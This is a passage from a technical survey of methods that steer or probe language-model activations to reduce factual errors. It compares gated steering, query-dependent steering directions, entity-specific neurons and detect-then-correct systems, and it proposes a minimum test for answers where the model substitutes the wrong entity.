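3. If $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$ (usually 0.4 or 0.5), delete the last ten tokens.
4. Write those tokens and the rest of the answer again, with steering of strength $r=p\,\alpha$.

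FASB steers more strongly when the estimated risk of error is higher. Its deletion step matters because a wrong name may already be in the text when the probes detect it. On written TruthfulQA answers, FASB raised Llama 2 7B Chat's joint score for truth and informativeness from 66.5% to 80.6%, compared with 76.1% for ITI. Without the deletion step, the score was 62.1%, lower than with no steering.

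Steering only some answers seems to have contributed little. FASB still scored 78.2% with the threshold at zero, where it steers every answer long enough to check. At the best threshold, 0.4, the probes flagged 407 answers. If that count comes from one half of the 817 questions, FASB steered nearly every answer in that half.

FASB also doesn't suit short answers, because it first checks the probes at the tenth token. "Ridley Scott" ends before that, so FASB would neither damage nor correct it. A variant that checks the finished answer and then rewrites it from the beginning would suit trivia better. It scored 82.0%, but each rewritten answer takes about twice as much computation.

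The paper illustrates variable steering strength with a question about the capital of the United States, where the answer "Paris" often needs stronger steering than "New York". But in neither case does the steering contain the information that the capital is Washington.

We can estimate how accurate such a gate would have to be for Gemma. Steering every answer repaired 14 and ruined 43. Suppose that a gate lets steering through on a share $g_w$ of wrong answers and a share $g_r$ of right ones, and that these answers flip as often as the others did. The expected net change is then

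$$14\,g_w-43\,g_r,$$

so the gate has to open at least three times as often on wrong answers as on right ones just to break even. If the gate used the H-neurons, and their 76.5% accuracy in *Detection Is Not Enough* held equally for right and wrong answers, it would allow about 10.7 repairs and 10.1 losses. That removes the net loss but leaves about 7 of the 30 wrong-entity substitutions. The true result could be worse, since a right answer with a close rival may both set off the detector and flip easily.

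A test on grade-school math problems had a similarly modest result. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B whether a solution would be wrong. The classifier scored up to 0.87, and the researchers intervened only on the 12.3% of problems it flagged.

One intervention inserted the word "Step" into solutions that the classifier had flagged, to prompt further reasoning. The classifier flagged solutions to about 162 of the 1,319 problems, of which 90 were wrong and about 72 were correct. The intervention corrected 26 of the wrong solutions but made 14 of the correct ones wrong, roughly a fifth, for a net gain of 0.91 percentage points in accuracy. Inserting the word in every solution lowered accuracy by 1.59 points.

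Those 14 reversals came from added text, not activation steering. When Sun and colleagues steered activations toward longer reasoning, accuracy rose by 0.76 points with the gate (a net gain of 10 problems) and by 0.38 to 0.45 points without it (5 or 6 problems). They don't report corrections and reversals separately for steering.

The gate's performance also depended heavily on the type of question. The same classifier scored only 0.64 on MMLU, and 0.60 on the original math problems when the model could format its solutions freely. A gate for trivia would probably need to be trained on trivia questions.

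A gate that rarely turns steering on protects correct answers more reliably. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested two models on 625 ordinary clinical prompts each. The hallucination gate opened on about 4% of ordinary prompts and the sycophancy gate on about 2%. The steered and unsteered answers had a word-overlap score of about 0.985 out of 1. However, word overlap is a poor check for substitutions, because replacing one drug name in a long answer barely changes the score.

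*GAPS* (2026) applies the same idea to single neurons. It steers a neuron only if its current activation fits the unwanted behavior better than the wanted one, which reduces unnecessary changes.

### Choosing a direction for each question

Unlike a fixed vector, a steering vector that depends on the model's activations could directly favor Scott for *Alien* and Cameron for *Aliens*, if the activations contain the answer and the method can extract it.

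Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, train two networks for this purpose and call the method QRAE. The first network chooses which attention heads to steer. For each training question and head, they compare the activations for several true answers with those for several false ones:

$$s=\frac{\lVert\mu^+-\mu^-\rVert^2}{\sigma^++\sigma^-+\epsilon}.$$

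Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two mean activations, $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ measure the spread around them, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means the head separates true from false answers to that question well. The network learns to predict the score, so it can choose 48 heads for a new question without labeled answers.

The second network adjusts the usual difference-of-means vector to suit each question. Its training first favors true answers over false ones, then the best answer over other true ones. On written TruthfulQA answers, QRAE raised the joint score of Llama 3 8B from 62.0% to 85.1%, while ITI reached 69.0%. Most of the gain came from adjusting the vector, which raised the score to 83.3% without the new choice of heads.

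Liao and colleagues tested transfer to TriviaQA only in multiple choice. Training on TruthfulQA raised TriviaQA accuracy by 3.7 points, while training on TriviaQA itself raised it by 14.5. The difference could arise because the method reads stored facts better after training on similar questions, or because it learns how the false options differ in style from the true ones, as a small model did on TruthfulQA in the experiment by Chandak and colleagues.

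During training, the second network also receives activations from a question with a labeled answer attached, so the right name is in the text, whereas in use it has only the question and whatever the model has written so far. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit questions whose answers nobody can verify.

*IDEEA* chooses among several directions without training a network. For each head, it groups the activations of true answers into two to six clusters and does the same for false answers. It pairs each false cluster with a true one and takes the direction from one center to the other,

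$$v^{j,i}=C_i^+-C_j^-,$$

where $C_i^+$ is the center of a true cluster and $C_j^-$ that of a false one. Of all the possible pairings, it uses the one whose directions are most similar to each other. As the model writes, the program then chooses a direction for each head, either the one most closely aligned with the current activation or the one belonging to the nearest cluster.

The version that uses alignment raised the joint score on written TruthfulQA answers by an average of 34.2% across six models, compared with 16.2% for ITI. These are relative gains, and much of the 34.2% comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from a low 0.279 to 0.572. Without that model, the average gain is about 20%. ITI scored slightly higher than this version on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

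Much of the improvement on Llama 2 7B came from fewer refusals, which fell from 36.5% to 8.1% of answers. The share of true answers hardly changed (93.7% to 92.9%), and since the judge counts refusals as true, most of the replies that replaced them must also have been true. That is a real benefit, but a model can correct a popular misconception without recalling a particular name.

*IDEEA* uses at most six directions per head, which can distinguish broad kinds of answers, such as plain assertions and refusals, but are unlikely to separate the directors of similar films. *TRACESTEER* found that in diffusion language models, steering with a direction that changed with the text could still make answers less reliable if its strength was fixed.

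A useful test would be to train these methods on one set of trivia questions, then have the model write answers to questions about other people and films. If a method corrected wrong answers more often than a fixed vector did, it would be using facts stored in the model, because it could not have learned those names from its own training questions.

### Intervening on the entity itself

Some neurons respond to one particular person, place or film, and changing them can affect which facts a model recalls. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such neurons for 200 popular entities from PopQA. They gave Qwen2.5-7B phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every perceptron neuron at the last token of the name. After rescaling each neuron by its activity on 399 general prompts, they ranked the neurons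 by

$$S=\frac{(\text{mean activity})^2}{\text{standard deviation}+\epsilon},$$

which favors neurons that respond both strongly and consistently to the entity.

For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six layers. Reversing the sign of Barack Obama's neuron and tripling its size reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of normal, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. The neurons of 131 entities passed a similar test.

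Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the placeholder's activation to an average over entities and switched on one entity's neuron. For 63.3% of 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer's first token was among the model's top five predictions. The figure was 1.8% with another entity's neuron or with the average alone.

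These controls make it hard to attribute the effect to a general disturbance. But the top-five measure is generous, since a model usually writes only its first choice. The researchers also picked the best of nine strengths for each entity, which may inflate the result. The effect was weaker in other models.

The injected entity is the subject of the question, not its answer. Switching on Obama's neuron helps the model recall Michelle Obama, but only because someone specified that X is Barack Obama. Someone could push the model directly toward "Ridley Scott" only if they already knew who directed *Alien*.

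Many trivia questions name their subject, though, so a program could strengthen the subject's contribution without knowing the answer. In the simplified sum for the *Alien* question, increasing the film's contribution by half would widen Scott's lead over Cameron from 0.5 to 0.75. If the model associated the film more strongly with Cameron, the same change would reinforce the wrong answer. The injection experiment can't show how often either would happen, because it used only questions the model could already answer.

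The method found separate neurons for *Alien* and *Aliens*, but some related entities share a top neuron, such as Japan and the Empire of Japan, or Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Strengthening a shared neuron could bring up facts about the wrong entity.

### Detecting an error and handing over

A detector doesn't need to identify the right name if the model can respond to a warning by reconsidering, withdrawing its answer or looking the fact up.

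Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system for long answers from Gemma 3 12B. One probe marks the words that make up each factual claim, and a second estimates whether the claim is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the program asks the model in a separate context to maintain, correct or retract it. The option to maintain means the model can keep a correct claim that the probe wrongly flagged.

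The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely. Two further probes rated the responses, one for corrections and one for retractions. The researchers had trained these probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. In use, the model writes 32 responses to each alarm. The program finds the most common action among them and picks the best-rated response that takes that action. It can insert this response into the answer before the model continues.

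The full system reduced false claims by 58%, which breaks down as follows:

- 10 points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the responses, which made the model more accurate in the rest of its answer.
- 13 points came from directly correcting or retracting claims.

Finding the right fact remained the hardest part. The probes caught 56% of false claims. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it corrected only about 12% of all its false claims and retracted about 20%. Still, each successful correction replaced a false claim with a true one from the model's own memory, which a gate alone can't do.

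Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the model had simply become less informative. Without inserted responses, the retrained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. With inserted responses, it made 59.1, so a small part of the reduction may come from making fewer claims.

Models seldom retract a wrong answer unprompted. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, gave models their own wrong answers and let them continue writing. One answer named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City. They kept only errors that the model could recognize when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its errors on one question set and 15% on another, and two other small models retracted between 1.5% and 13%. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% on the first set.

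A probe trained on other datasets to separate right from wrong answers predicted these retractions better than it predicted whether the answers were right. Yang and Jia interpret the probe's output as the model's momentary belief, which can conflict with the answer the model gives when asked separately.

To test whether this belief causes retraction, they steered along the difference between the mean activations on right and wrong answers, changing activations only at the answer's last token. Steering toward "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, while steering toward "right" nearly eliminated retraction.

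However, steering toward "wrong" didn't make the retractions more accurate. When the text continued with "is" after the name, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 97% of wrong answers with steering, up from 57% without it, but only 50% of its retractions were justified, down from 83%. Half of the answers in this test were right, so the steered model was retracting right and wrong answers about equally often.

Fine-tuning worked better. After training on examples labeled correct or incorrect, the model retracted 85% of its wrong answers on the same questions, and 78% of its retractions were justified.

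This result also suggests a risk for ordinary truthfulness steering, which adds a similar "right minus wrong" vector at every token. If steering changes the answer to "James Cameron" and continues after the name, it may also make the model less likely to retract that answer. Stopping the steering after the first three tokens might avoid this second effect.

A simpler option is to abstain whenever a detector flags an answer as wrong. Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly, and the detector is right 76.5% of the time on both right and wrong answers. Abstaining then removes about 153 wrong answers and 70 right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, abstaining raises the score when $c$ exceeds $70/153$, or about 0.46.

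Searching could preserve many of those 70 right answers and can also supply facts that the model never stored. The detector then only triggers a search, so a false alarm wastes some time rather than losing a right answer. The result still depends on finding a reliable page about the right entity, and a search for *Alien* can easily return pages about its sequels.

### A minimum test for truthfulness interventions

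Nguyen's *Core story* argues that researchers should separately test whether their measurements are sound, where a signal is, whether changing it controls behavior, and what happens outside the original task. For wrong-entity substitution, a minimum test of the last two would have four parts:

1. Have the model write its own answers to questions with one undisputed answer, such as those in TriviaQA, with and without the intervention. Use greedy decoding, supply no options and keep the whole reply. Choose the strength on separate questions beforehand.
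2. Label both replies to each question and publish the full transition table, including how many right answers became a different name.
3. Repeat the test with several random directions of the same length, at the same heads and tokens. For a gated method, keep the gate's decisions the same, so that only the direction changes.
4. Report abstentions separately, and show how many replaced right answers and how many replaced wrong ones.

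A gated method also needs a comparison with a gate that opens at random just as often. Otherwise, a smaller loss might only be the result of less steering.

The published tests cover parts of this list. *Steering When Necessary*, Liao and colleagues, and *IDEEA* score written TruthfulQA answers, but those scores don't show which right answers became wrong. *IDEEA* also reports refusals separately. Liao and colleagues compared their chosen heads with randomly chosen ones, but they used the same steering vector for both, so the comparison doesn't test whether the vector's direction matters.

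The test also needs enough questions. Suppose a truth direction replaces a correct answer with a wrong name on 6% of all questions, as in Gemma, and a random direction does so on 3%. Detecting that difference would take about 750 questions per condition (for 80% power at the 5% significance level, treating the two runs as independent). The 500 questions in Nguyen's test were enough to establish a loss of accuracy, but might not be enough to show that the truth direction causes more substitutions than a random one.
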